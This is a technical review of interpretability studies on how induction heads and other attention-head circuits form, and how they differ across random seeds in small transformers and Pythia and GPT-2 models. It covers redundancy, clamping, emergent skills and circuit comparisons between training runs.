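Head 3 could do nearly all of the task alone, and the other seven heads together could replace it. Ablating any one of those seven had almost no effect, although several of them could do much of the task alone. Ablating one head at a time can therefore make two runs look different even when both use the same method.

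### Why extra induction heads form

To find out why the model develops more heads than it needs, Singh and colleagues retrained it from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head switched on, repeating this for each of the eight heads. Every head learned to solve the task almost perfectly, but later than the full model did. With Head 3 and any one other head switched on, training was nearly as fast as with all eight.

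Extra heads therefore speed up learning, even though the finished model doesn't need them. Training also doesn't penalise redundancy, so it will strengthen any head that can reduce the model's remaining errors.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the later heads form to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. Head 3 on its own got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. If other heads specialised in these cases, they should do better on them than on the full set. But Head 5, for example, got only 56% of them right, compared with 65% overall. These sequences seem to be harder for the other heads too.

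The heads differ in how well they copy particular labels. When Singh and colleagues gave each head a perfect attention pattern, so that only its copying could go wrong, Head 3 made relatively more mistakes on two of the five labels, while Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two. This could be a division of labour, but Head 3 made only 58 mistakes in this test, and they consider the overall evidence mixed.

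The first layer has redundancy as well. It contains three previous-token heads, and each can supply more than chance accuracy to at least one of the strongest induction heads. One of them feeds three different induction heads. The other five first-layer heads are not idle, as another experiment showed. Singh and colleagues removed groups of first-layer heads while keeping either the attention patterns or the values in the second layer as they had been:

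| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with second-layer patterns kept | Accuracy with second-layer values kept |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads hardly matter if the second layer already attends to the right places, so they mainly direct its attention. The other five heads mostly affect what the second layer copies. The full circuit is therefore much larger than one previous-token head and one induction head. Two runs could follow the same steps with quite different connections between heads, so comparing only individual connections would understate their similarity.

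### Three sub-circuits that depend on one another

Why does accuracy stay flat for so long and then rise so suddenly? Singh and colleagues studied this by clamping, which means fixing part of the computation at its ideal result throughout training and letting the model learn the rest. They identified three sub-circuits:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies information about it forward.
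2. A second-layer head matches the current picture with that information, and so finds the right label.
3. The second-layer head copies the label to the output.

None of these has to be complete before the others can start, but each is of little use without the other two. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that learns three lists of numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its error depends on how far their product is from a target:

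$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{*}\, b_j^{*}\, c_k^{*} - a_i\, b_j\, c_k\right)^2$$

The stars mark the target values. The size of each update to $a$ depends on $b$ and $c$, so $a$ hardly changes while both are close to zero. If all three start small, learning is slow at first and then accelerates, because growth in each one speeds up the others. If $b$ and $c$ start at their target values, $a$ improves smoothly from the beginning.

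The real model behaved similarly. With the first sub-circuit clamped, the abrupt improvement came after about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. With the first two clamped, the model learned to copy labels without any plateau. Adding more characters to the task slowed the matching sub-circuit, and adding more labels slowed the copying sub-circuit.

In another clamping experiment, Singh and colleagues forced one second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label. The model still learned the task quickly, but by a different method, copying both labels and then subtracting the wrong one. The researchers sometimes saw such "anti-induction" heads form without clamping in versions of the task with two labels, but not in versions with more.

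### What held across five sets of starting weights

Singh and colleagues repeated their experiments with five seeds for the starting weights, which gave them 40 second-layer heads to compare. Heads with greater induction strength were consistently better at solving the task alone, and the strongest could mostly solve it. The analysis of the three sub-circuits also held across seeds. The effect of adding labels was less consistent, since with some seeds the model learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

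Changing the data order made little or no difference. The labelling task has only 78,400 training sequences, all with the same structure, so any two orders train the model in much the same way. This result may not carry over to language models, where both the starting weights and the data order seem to matter.

The appendix summarises these checks but does not give the number of strong induction heads for each seed, so we know that redundancy recurs in this task but not how much it varies.

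Another experiment shows that the starting weights affect how the first layer passes information to the second. Singh and colleagues trained three models from different starting weights, then paired each model's trained first layer with the untrained second layer from one of them. That second layer learned much faster with the first layer from its own run than with either of the others, although all three first layers contained working previous-token heads.

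This makes sense because the residual stream's coordinates differ between runs, so the second layer has to learn to read different ones. But the second layer always came from the same run, so that run's first layer might simply have been the best of the three. Repeating the test with second layers from the other two runs could rule this out.

### One or two induction heads in a language model

Eight induction heads in one layer may be unusual, since the labelling task requires little besides induction. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied a language model with a similar layout, two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. The model has about 3 million parameters and was trained on part of the Pile for around 50,000 steps.

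They sorted the heads into types by what each attends to and which predictions get worse without it. Besides previous-token and induction heads, they found a current-token head, which attends almost entirely to the current token, and many multigram heads. Multigram heads memorise common token sequences, sometimes with gaps, such as an opening bracket and the closing one that follows later.

Wang and colleagues then asked whether they could recognise these types from how each head develops. Their measure, the refined local learning coefficient, describes how precisely training has to set a head's weights. Take a head with weights $v^*$ and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings that change the loss by less than $t$. The coefficient is

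$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0^+} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}.$$

If halving the permitted change in loss halves the volume, $\lambda$ is 1, and if it cuts the volume to an eighth, $\lambda$ is 3. The higher a head's coefficient, the more precisely its weights must be set to keep the loss nearly unchanged. Wang and colleagues interpret the coefficient as the amount of information that the head stores.

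Nobody can compute this volume directly for a real head, so they estimate it by repeatedly disturbing the head's weights and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(v)] - \ell_n(v^*)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples of text, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with low loss. The method assumes that no small change to the weights would lower the loss, which is rarely true midway through training. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

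The heads' curves start out alike and then separate. By the end, induction heads have low coefficients, as expected for a simple rule, while heads that memorise many sequences have high ones. An algorithm that grouped the heads only by the shape and height of their curves recovered the types that the researchers had identified from the heads' behaviour. The match is encouraging, but the researchers chose the number of groups by eye and had only eight curves in each layer.

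Next, they trained the model three more times with different seeds. The table gives the layer and head number of each specialised head, counting from zero:

| Run | Current-token heads | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | (0,5) | (0,1), (0,4) | (1,6), (1,7) |
| 2 | (0,6) | (0,1) | (1,0) |
| 3 | (0,2) | (0,4) | (1,6) |
| 4 | (0,6) | (0,0), (0,3) | (1,1), (1,3) |

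The remaining heads all appear to be multigram heads. All three specialised roles appear in every run, but runs 2 and 3 have half as many previous-token and induction heads as the other two. With four runs, a role that appears in all of them could still be missing from up to 53% of all possible runs, at the 95% confidence level. This is a real concern for current-token heads, but less of one for induction heads, because we have much more evidence for them from other models.

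Head numbers can't be compared across runs, so the shared position of the current-token head in runs 2 and 4, (0,6), means little. The two runs with two induction heads also have two previous-token heads. An extra previous-token head might make it easier for a second induction head to form, or the other way round. The match could also be chance, since two unrelated types of extra head, each found in two runs, would occur in the same two runs one time in six. Testing this would take many more runs.

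The groups from the original run also fit the curves from the new runs fairly well, so heads with the same role seem to develop similarly regardless of the seed. However, in run 2 the method mistakenly grouped a previous-token head with the current-token heads, and in run 3 it failed to separate the current-token head from the others. The curves give a useful first guess at what a head does, but researchers would still need to check its behaviour.

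When a run has two induction heads, they can have different roles. In the original run, head (1,7) formed several thousand steps before head (1,6), and the later head matters more for code, punctuation and special characters. Their overall coefficients were nearly identical at the end of training but differed when measured on code alone. It would be useful to know whether the single induction heads in runs 2 and 3 handle both kinds of text or whether those models are worse at one of them.

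### How a head comes to take a role

Within a layer, all heads have the same architecture and receive the same data. If two heads started with identical weights, they would receive identical updates, and only random disturbances such as dropout or hardware noise could make them differ. Small differences in the starting weights therefore normally allow one head, and not another, to become an induction head, though the data can influence which differences grow.

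*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) analyses this early period mathematically in a simplified model. In that model, heads that start out nearly alike stay close to the path that identical heads would follow, at least for some time. The distance between them grows at most exponentially, but this bound can't be used to predict which head will take a given role.

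Singh and colleagues compare the development of induction heads to a race. When they trained each second-layer head separately, Head 3 learned the task fastest, and it was also the first to develop in the full model. Across the five seeds, heads that learned faster alone tended to become stronger in the full model, but the relationship is fairly loose. Head 1, for example, was the second to develop in the full model, although it was the third slowest alone. Head 3 may have helped Head 1 develop, but training Head 3 with one other head at a time didn't reproduce the full model's order either.

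The most direct evidence comes from Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They trained models with three layers and one head per layer, so the induction circuit could use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. They varied how strongly, at the start of training, the layer 2 head used information from layer 1 to find a match and how strongly the layer 3 head used information from layer 2. They tried several thousand combinations of these two strengths, with everything else set to zero, and used ablation to identify which circuit each model learned.

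The starting strengths determined which circuit won. The boundaries between outcomes were often sharp, so a tiny change near one could lead to a different circuit. But the circuit with the strongest start didn't always win. A strong link between layers 1 and 2 helped the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which doesn't use that link. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both links to be strong, although it uses only one.

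Musat and colleagues suggest that this happens because the circuits affect one another. The circuits in layers 1–2 and 1–3 both need a previous-token head in layer 1, so they can develop together. The circuit in layers 2–3 uses layer 2 for a different purpose, which conflicts with both. A strong link between layers 2 and 3 might therefore hold back the circuit in layers 1–3 and allow the one in layers 1–2 to dominate. The training curves of 12 example runs seem to fit this explanation, but it remains a conjecture.

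These results support Trott's suggestion that training has several stable arrangements and that the seed determines which one a model reaches. They don't prove that this is why previous-token heads in Pythia end up in different layers. Musat and colleagues fixed the value and output matrices and trained only seven quantities, whereas Pythia has many heads per layer and is trained on real text. Such restrictions may not distort the process much, at least in simpler models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small model with 19 quantities, three of which make up the induction head. Training only those three gave very similar results.

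Competition could also explain why the language models studied by Wang and colleagues stop at one or two induction heads. Musat and colleagues prove a related result for a model that can either memorise pairs of tokens or find them in the text with an induction circuit. Memorisation usually comes first. Once it works, the average training signal for the induction circuit shrinks to about

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

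of its original size. Here $f_r$ is the share of cases with rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and $f_v$ is the share of the remaining cases in which the memorised answer is wrong. If these are 10% and 20%, the signal falls to 28%. An existing induction head might weaken the signal for further ones in the same way, but the proof doesn't cover that case. In the labelling task, the other seven heads developed despite Head 3's lead.

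However, a head's role can change during training. In Wang and colleagues' original run, both previous-token heads began as multigram heads. Heads may also continue to affect one another after they form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examined changes in the induction scores of all heads in two Pythia models. In the 14M model, the scores changed by at most about 0.1 and mostly in the same direction. In the 160M model, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger. This looks like compensation, though the scores alone don't show that one change caused the other.

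Researchers could test which starting differences matter by swapping only the initial query and key matrices between two heads in the same layer. If the induction role moved with these matrices, the head's early advantage would come from where it attends, and if the role stayed, the advantage would come from what the head copies. Swapping all the initial weights would be less informative because it would only renumber the heads, so the roles would move with the weights.

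## Skills that only some seeds acquire, and the attention patterns behind them

Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every model with more than one layer, but other abilities develop less reliably. Two runs of the same small model can do equally well on familiar examples, yet only one may be able to add numbers longer than those it trained on. This is a bigger difference than a head forming in a different layer, because one model lacks the skill altogether.

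### Two clusters of runs

Researchers call an ability emergent if it seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Some believe that only models above that size can learn it. Others argue that the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose instead that size changes the odds of learning the ability, and that most studies miss this because they train only one model of each size.

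Zhao and colleagues mainly tested addition. The models trained on examples of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They wrote each answer from the last digit to the first and got markers that showed which digits belong together. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The team trained 200 seeds of each model size, varying either the number of layers (1 to 12) or the number of heads per layer (also 1 to 12).

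At the smallest sizes, every run failed. At many larger sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one low and one high, with few in between. As the models grew, more runs fell in the high cluster. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the answers right. Both the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually with size, except for a sharper change from two layers to three.

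Models also need a minimum size to acquire these skills. In a second task, Zhao and colleagues trained models to count from one number to another, using 250 seeds per size. The sequences had up to 30 numbers in training and up to 60 in the test. No single-layer model could count to the longer length, however wide it was, although all of them were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. In the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

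All-or-nothing scoring could produce two clusters by itself, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure. For each test answer $x$, they took the loss on its worst token, and then averaged over the test set $X$:

$$\text{error}(f, X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\ \max_{i}\ L\bigl(f(x_{0 \ldots i-1}),\, x_i\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $L$ is its loss on one token. This measure changes smoothly as the model improves. The addition runs still formed two clusters, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation.

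### A smooth average and a sudden jump

Chance can look like a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that failed runs score 0% and successful runs score 90% at every size, and that only the share of successful runs changes with size.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score | One run per size | One run per size, again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
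| Second | 40% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Largest | 80% | 72% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average rises by 18 points at every step. But a researcher who trains one model per size has about a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%, at a size that depends on chance. There is also a 39% chance that a larger model does worse than a smaller one, as in the last column.

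Using the same seed number at every size doesn't give the models related starting points, because models of different shapes need different numbers of weights. Zhao and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with size for some seed numbers and jumped for others, but each point on those curves is a separate random draw.

On the counting task, the average score first fell and then recovered as the models got wider. The successful runs (here, those with at least 50% accuracy) kept improving with width, so the dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded. An average over a few seeds could easily suggest that wider models count less well, when they only learn to count less often.

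### The same split in language tasks

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with a finished model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained the whole model further, using 80 seeds for each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects.

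When MMLU made up 5% of the training text, most runs scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored at about the guessing level or better. For a model three times as large, 10% was enough to reach this level.

The split at 10% also appears in the loss, and a statistical test rejects a single cluster (p < 0.001). The training losses of 80 seeds, by contrast, formed one smooth peak, so ordinary noise in training doesn't split runs this way. Still, this experiment is weaker evidence about retraining than the addition task, because all 80 runs shared most of their starting weights and differed mainly in whether they relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question.

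The third task shows a different kind of split, in which both outcomes are working solutions. The models had to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark will run", English speakers move the main verb's auxiliary to the front and ask "Will the dog that can bark run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that bark will run?" Both rules fitted every question in the training data, so only new sentences could show which one a model had learned. A model scores 100% on these sentences if it follows the English rule and 0% if it follows the simpler one.

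Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds per setting from scratch. With three layers, most models scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. These larger models followed a rule more consistently, but the seed determined which one. Changing the other training sentences to favour the English rule made it more common, but some runs still learned the simpler one.

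Such differences had appeared in smaller studies. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) trained several copies of the same recurrent network, an older type of model that reads one word at a time, on a syntactic task. The copies differed only in their starting weights and the order of the examples, but on new kinds of sentences, their accuracy on the first word of the answer ranged from 17% to 90%. Zhao and colleagues used enough seeds to show how results are distributed across that kind of range.

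None of these experiments examined the models' internals, so a failed run might lack a particular head, or it might have all the right heads but use them poorly.

### When a skill appears in Pythia

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the PolyPythias, examining when each of the fifty runs acquires a skill.

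They tested each skill with a single prompt $x$ that has one correct next token $y^*$. If $p_t(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y$ after $t$ training steps, the point of emergence is

$$t^* = \min\bigl\{t : \arg\max_{y}\, p_t(y \mid x) = y^*\bigr\},$$

the first step at which the correct token is the most probable of all tokens. A binary search over the 154 checkpoints finds it with about eight tests. This only works if a model keeps a skill once it has it, which Baherwani and colleagues checked. They then placed the point of emergence halfway between the first successful checkpoint and the one before. If a run first succeeds at step 40,000, for example, its estimate is 39,500.

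In the copying task, the prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. Some runs of smaller models never learned this, but all ten runs at 160M and all ten at 410M did. The timing varied between seeds at the same model size, and larger models learned the task earlier on average. Ten successes out of ten at a given size are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

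This variation is surprising because previous-token heads and induction heads form early in Pythia, and previous-token heads form at nearly the same time in every run. Even the smaller models learned a shorter repetition task fairly early, as the early heads would suggest. In that task, the model sees "atten" followed by "tion" once and then has to complete a second "atten". So a run can have the heads that seem to matter for copying and still fail at a harder version of the task.

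### Giving an earlier model later attention patterns

In each run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues suspected that the model had just learned where to attend. They tested this as follows:

1. Take the first checkpoint with the skill and the one just before it. Give the later model the prompt and record the attention pattern $A'$ of one head.
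2. Run the earlier model on the same prompt, but replace that head's own pattern with $A'$. The head still uses its own value and output matrices, so it now adds $W_O \sum_j A'_{ij} W_V x_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$.
3. Measure how much the probability of the right token rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and rank the heads by the gain.
5. Impose the patterns of the top 16 heads on the earlier model together.

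In the copying task, the 16 patterns together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Two of these heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to clear patterns, with one attending to the previous token and the other to the token it had to copy.

Baherwani and colleagues found similar results in three other tasks: the short repetition task, continuing a numbered list, and indirect object identification (the task with John, Mary and the drink that Tigges and colleagues used). In each, larger models learned the skill earlier on average, the probability of the right token jumped, and imposing more of the selected patterns raised it further. No single head accounted for a whole jump, but in the indirect-object task, one head attended mainly to "John" before the jump and to the correct name, "Mary", after it.

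Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning attention patterns is the bottleneck for such skills. The experiment partly supports this, because the new patterns alone made the skill appear in the earlier model. Its value matrices and later layers must therefore already have been good enough.

But the test can't show that the selected heads themselves had to learn something. An induction head's attention pattern depends on what a previous-token head has written to the residual stream. If the previous-token head improves, the induction head's pattern changes even if its own weights stay the same. Imposing the later pattern on the induction head then supplies the result of a change in the previous-token head.

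The way Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads also makes the results look tidier. Many of the most influential heads were turning into attention sinks. To focus on interpretable patterns, they dropped every head whose attention to the first token rose at all positions, so it is unsurprising that the remaining heads had interpretable patterns. They also ranked and tested the heads on the same prompt. A comparison with 16 randomly chosen heads would help, especially in the 14M model, where 16 heads are two-thirds of the total, compared with only 4% in the 410M model.

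### One prompt per skill

Baherwani and colleagues used single prompts in their timing experiments because different prompts for the same skill produce jumps at different times, even within one run. Some of the variation they attribute to seeds may therefore reflect how each run handles one particular string. One run might copy one string at step 20,000 and another at step 60,000, while a second run does the reverse.

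They checked whether different prompts depend on the same heads by comparing the top 16 heads for one prompt with the top 16 for another. They did this within each of the seven 410M runs, out of ten, that could copy every test string.

| Run (Pythia-410M) | Heads shared between two prompts, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Original | 10 |
| Seed 4 | 8 |
| Seed 5 | 7 |
| Seed 1 | 5 |
| Seeds 6 and 7 | 4 each |
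| Seed 9 | 2 |

On average, only about 6 of a run's 16 copying heads are the same on a different prompt, although Baherwani and colleagues describe the overlap as high. Random choices would share about 1.5 heads, so most runs clearly reuse some of them, but in seed 9 the overlap is barely above chance. If two runs shared 6 of their 16 copying heads after matching, they would be about as similar to each other as one run is to itself on a different prompt.

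The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a skill that developed steadily between two of them would still seem to appear in a single jump. This hardly affects comparisons between seeds that learn a task tens of thousands of steps apart, but it does affect claims about how abruptly they learn it.

### Learning one row at a time

Real text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task that does. The model reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three of the old ones, and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1. If a new bit depends on the 2nd, 5th and 11th old bits, for example, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the new bit is 0. In matrix form, the task is

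$$x' = A x \bmod 2,$$

where each row of $A$ contains three ones that mark the old bits to use. The right attention pattern for each new bit is therefore a row of $A$.

A model with one layer and eight heads learned this in steps. Its overall loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped each time the model got one more row right. During one drop, two heads narrowed their attention from all 16 bits to the ones needed for that row. The suddenness makes sense, because knowing two of the three bits is no better than knowing none when the answer still depends on the third, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A head's attention pattern therefore does little to lower the loss until it is nearly complete.

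Runs with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times. Every row has three ones, so no row should be much harder than another, and the order is probably due to chance. However, Baherwani and colleagues sampled a matrix for each training run, and it isn't clear whether the seeds they compared used the same matrix.

This experiment also gives the best evidence that attention is the bottleneck, because the researchers could change training itself. With a bonus added to the attention scores of the correct bits, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version with eight relevant bits per row, a normal model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with the bonus finished in under 1,000.

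Adding heads also helped models learn the artificial task. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for useful patterns independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find them. This could explain why large Pythia models acquire skills more reliably, since the 14M model has 24 heads and the 410M model has 384. But the explanation can't be applied directly to Pythia, because adding layers made the artificial task harder to learn even though it also added heads. The task also differs from copying because its correct pattern depends only on position, whereas an induction head has to respond to content.

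### Indirect object identification in different seeds

Indirect object identification is a good task for comparing circuits between seeds because researchers know the main steps of its circuit in GPT-2 small and Pythia.

The success rate depends on the scoring. Baherwani and colleagues require "Mary" to be the most probable token, and report that most seeds of models around the size of GPT-2 small often fail. Other studies only require "Mary" to be more probable than "John". A model that gives 20% to "the", 15% to "Mary" and 1% to "John" fails the first test and passes the second. Nearly every fully trained model passes the second test, so it is more useful to ask whether the seeds succeed in the same way.

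*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that Pythia models go through an early period in which they prefer the wrong name, and this seems to happen across seeds. In the original 160M model, accuracy fell to 32% at step 2,000, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names, and later rose to nearly 100%. Nine other 160M runs had the same dip, with minimums between 15% and 36%. Three of these were the mislabelled weight-seed runs, which repeat the original run with small disturbances. Their minimums still ranged from 27% to 36%, so the depth of the dip can vary even without different starting weights or data.

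Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two groups of components that develop at different times. Early on, some heads copy the repeated name and so favour "John", while the head that later does most to lower the probability of "John" is hardly active. In the original 160M model, this later head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000, but 85% at step 3,000. Copying its final weights into the step-2,000 model closed 35% of the gap to the finished model's performance. Doing the same with eight randomly chosen heads made performance slightly worse.

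They then examined two seeds of GPT-2 small from Mistral, a Stanford project that released five such models. In the finished models, the head whose replacement did the most damage was (10,10) in one run and (10,7) in the other, counting layers and heads from zero. At step 1,500, replacing either head had almost no effect, so the order of development was the same in both runs.

The role appeared in layer 10 in both runs, but in heads with different numbers. Dahiya and Blondin take the different numbers as a sign that the order of development is more stable than the components involved. But head numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so the different numbers are no evidence that the components differ.

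*Same behavior, different mechanism*, a study of all five Mistral models, supports this reading. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that determines the answer. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, and therefore in the right answer. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last token with those from the other prompt. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer on more than 90% of 2,048 pairs.

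No single head was sufficient in any model. In each of the five seeds, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was.

| Model | Smallest sufficient set (layer, head) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | (8,4), (10,10) | 96.3% |
| Seed 49 | (8,0), (10,7) | 90.7% |
| Seed 81 | (8,7), (10,5) | 97.5% |
| Seed 343 | (8,6), (10,0) | 90.5% |
| Seed 777 | (8,7), (9,0) | 95.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | (7,9), (8,6), (8,10) | 90.5% |

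Every seed's pair has one head in layer 8, and in four of the five pairs the other head is in layer 10. Even if each pair were drawn at random from the last six layers, all five would share a layer at most about once in 60 attempts. Seeds 21 and 49 are the two models that Dahiya and Blondin studied. The heads they identified, (10,10) and (10,7), are also in the table, so two different methods picked out the same head in each run.

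He and colleagues emphasise how much circuits can differ between equally accurate models. Their clearest example uses much smaller networks: 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, trained to track whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but the smallest sufficient set of units had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

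The evidence from the GPT-2 seeds is weaker. OpenAI's model needs three heads, but it also had different training data, so the seed may not be the reason. Among the five Mistral models, the number of heads differs only at a stricter threshold of 95%, where seeds 49 and 343 need three and the others two. The number can change by as much within a single run. Over the second half of training, the best pair in seed 21 moved between 93.7% and 96.3%, so the model needed two heads, then three, then two again, while its accuracy hardly changed.

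The table covers only the end of the circuit, because the swaps change heads at the last token. They can't show which earlier heads detect that "John" appears twice or how that information reaches layer 8. In OpenAI's model, all three heads are S-inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name. The layer 8 heads in the other models may have the same role, but He and colleagues didn't test this.

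No published study seems to have compared the complete circuit for this task across seeds. Tigges and colleagues had only one run of each model size. The Mistral models would suit this comparison, since all five can do the task and at least part of the circuit is in similar layers. A researcher could identify the head types in each model separately, then test whether the connections between them account for the same share of the effect in each model.

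## Six runs of a 51-million-parameter model that retrieve a codeword with different heads

The five GPT-2 runs that He and colleagues compared have at least part of their circuit in similar layers. In a smaller model with a simpler task, the layers differ much more between runs. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 51 million parameters on a memory task and on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. Xu later compared six runs of this design and tried to find the heads that perform the memory task in each.

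The model has eight layers with 16 heads each. About one training sequence in ten contains the words "The secret code is" followed by one of 512 codewords. Unrelated text follows, then the question "What is the secret code?", which the model has to answer with the codeword. The main test has 2,000 such examples, with gaps of 5 to 30 tokens between the codeword and the question. A harder test has longer gaps and distracting words.

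### Finding heads whose output depends on the codeword

Before the model learns the task, a head might attend to the same word of the question in every example, so its output is nearly the same each time. If the head learns to attend to the codeword, its output varies with the codeword. Xu's method is to look for this change.

In this model, a head's output at one position is a list of 32 numbers, before the output matrix. Xu recorded each head's output at the question in all 2,000 examples, which gives a table with 2,000 rows and 32 columns. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits the table into perpendicular directions and gives the strength $\sigma_k$ of each. The participation ratio measures how many directions the outputs use:

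$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

If all the outputs point the same way, one share $p_k$ is 1 and the ratio is 1. If they spread evenly over ten directions, the ratio is 10, and the maximum here is 32. If three directions have shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter, the ratio is about 2.8. (The name usually refers to a slightly different formula, $1/\sum_k p_k^2$, which has the same minimum and maximum.)

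Xu computed the ratio at checkpoints between steps 200 and 1,000, while the model was learning the task, and selected the heads whose ratio changed most. The method requires examples of the task and the position where the model has to answer, but not the right answers. A high ratio doesn't prove that a head retrieves the codeword, since the output of a head that attends to random words in the story would vary too.

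In the run with seed 42, the ratios of four heads in the first layer rose from between 1.6 and 2.7 at step 400 to between 22 and 25 by step 1,000. In the other runs, the method selected only heads in late layers. Layer and head numbers in the table start at zero.

| Seed | Selected heads |
|---|---|
| 42 | Layer 0: 3, 6, 14, 15 |
| 271 | Layer 6: 1, 10; layer 7: 9, 15 |
| 149 | Layer 6: 2, 5, 6, 7; layer 7: 13 |
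| 256 | Layer 5: 10; layer 6: 2, 4; layer 7: 6, 13 |
| 123 | Layer 5: 5; layer 6: 5, 11; layer 7: 2, 4, 13 |
| 314 | Layer 5: 7, 14, 15; layer 7: 0, 5 |

The selected heads stand out less clearly in some runs than in others. In seed 42, the ratios of the four selected heads changed by 20 to 23, compared with 12 for the next head. In seeds 271 and 149, those of the selected heads changed by only 9 to 11. Xu reports that no first-layer head in seed 271 changed by more than 11, which leaves open whether some came close to being selected.

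Xu then checked where the selected heads attend. In seed 42, each head puts 14% to 27% of its attention on the codeword, 42 to 95 times as much as on an average other position. The late heads in the other runs are more selective, with averages of 125 to 262 times as much. But about 10 to 12 heads in the relevant layers of these runs attend to the codeword, so the method finds only about half of them.

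Xu concludes that the runs use the same mechanism in different places. The attention patterns support this, but the heads may find the codeword in different ways. A first-layer head receives only the words and their positions, because no earlier head has added any context. Its input for each word doesn't show whether that word came after "The secret code is", so the head probably has to recognise the codewords themselves, which a model could learn because there are only 512. A head in layer 6 could use the surrounding sentence, much as an induction head uses information about the preceding token. Placing a second codeword elsewhere in the story, without the sentence that introduces it, would test this. If the first-layer heads attend to both codewords and the late heads only to the right one, the runs have learned different algorithms.

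### Removing each run's own heads

Xu set the outputs of the selected heads to zero to test whether the models rely on them. In seed 42 at step 4,000, removing the four selected heads lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15. Removing four other first-layer heads as a control left it at 0.85, and removing all 16 heads in the layer lowered it to 0.13. The selected heads matter much less for ordinary text. Removing them raised the loss from 1.71 to 1.82, about as much as removing the control heads did (1.80). Removing the whole layer raised it to 3.96.

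The four heads can partly replace one another. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.25, a total of 0.37, while removing all four together lowered it by 0.69. Singh and colleagues found similar redundancy among induction heads.

In the other runs, too, accuracy fell when Xu removed the selected heads, at least midway through training:

| Seed | Accuracy at step 4,000 | Without the run's own heads | Accuracy at step 10,000 | Without the run's own heads |
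|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.843 | 0.151 | 0.995 | 0.173 |
| 271 (at step 2,000) | 0.526 | 0.273 | – | – |
| 149 | 0.832 | 0.329 | – | – |
| 256 | 0.827 | 0.335 | 0.945 | 0.812 |
| 123 | 0.571 | 0.217 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| 314 | 0.680 | 0.367 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

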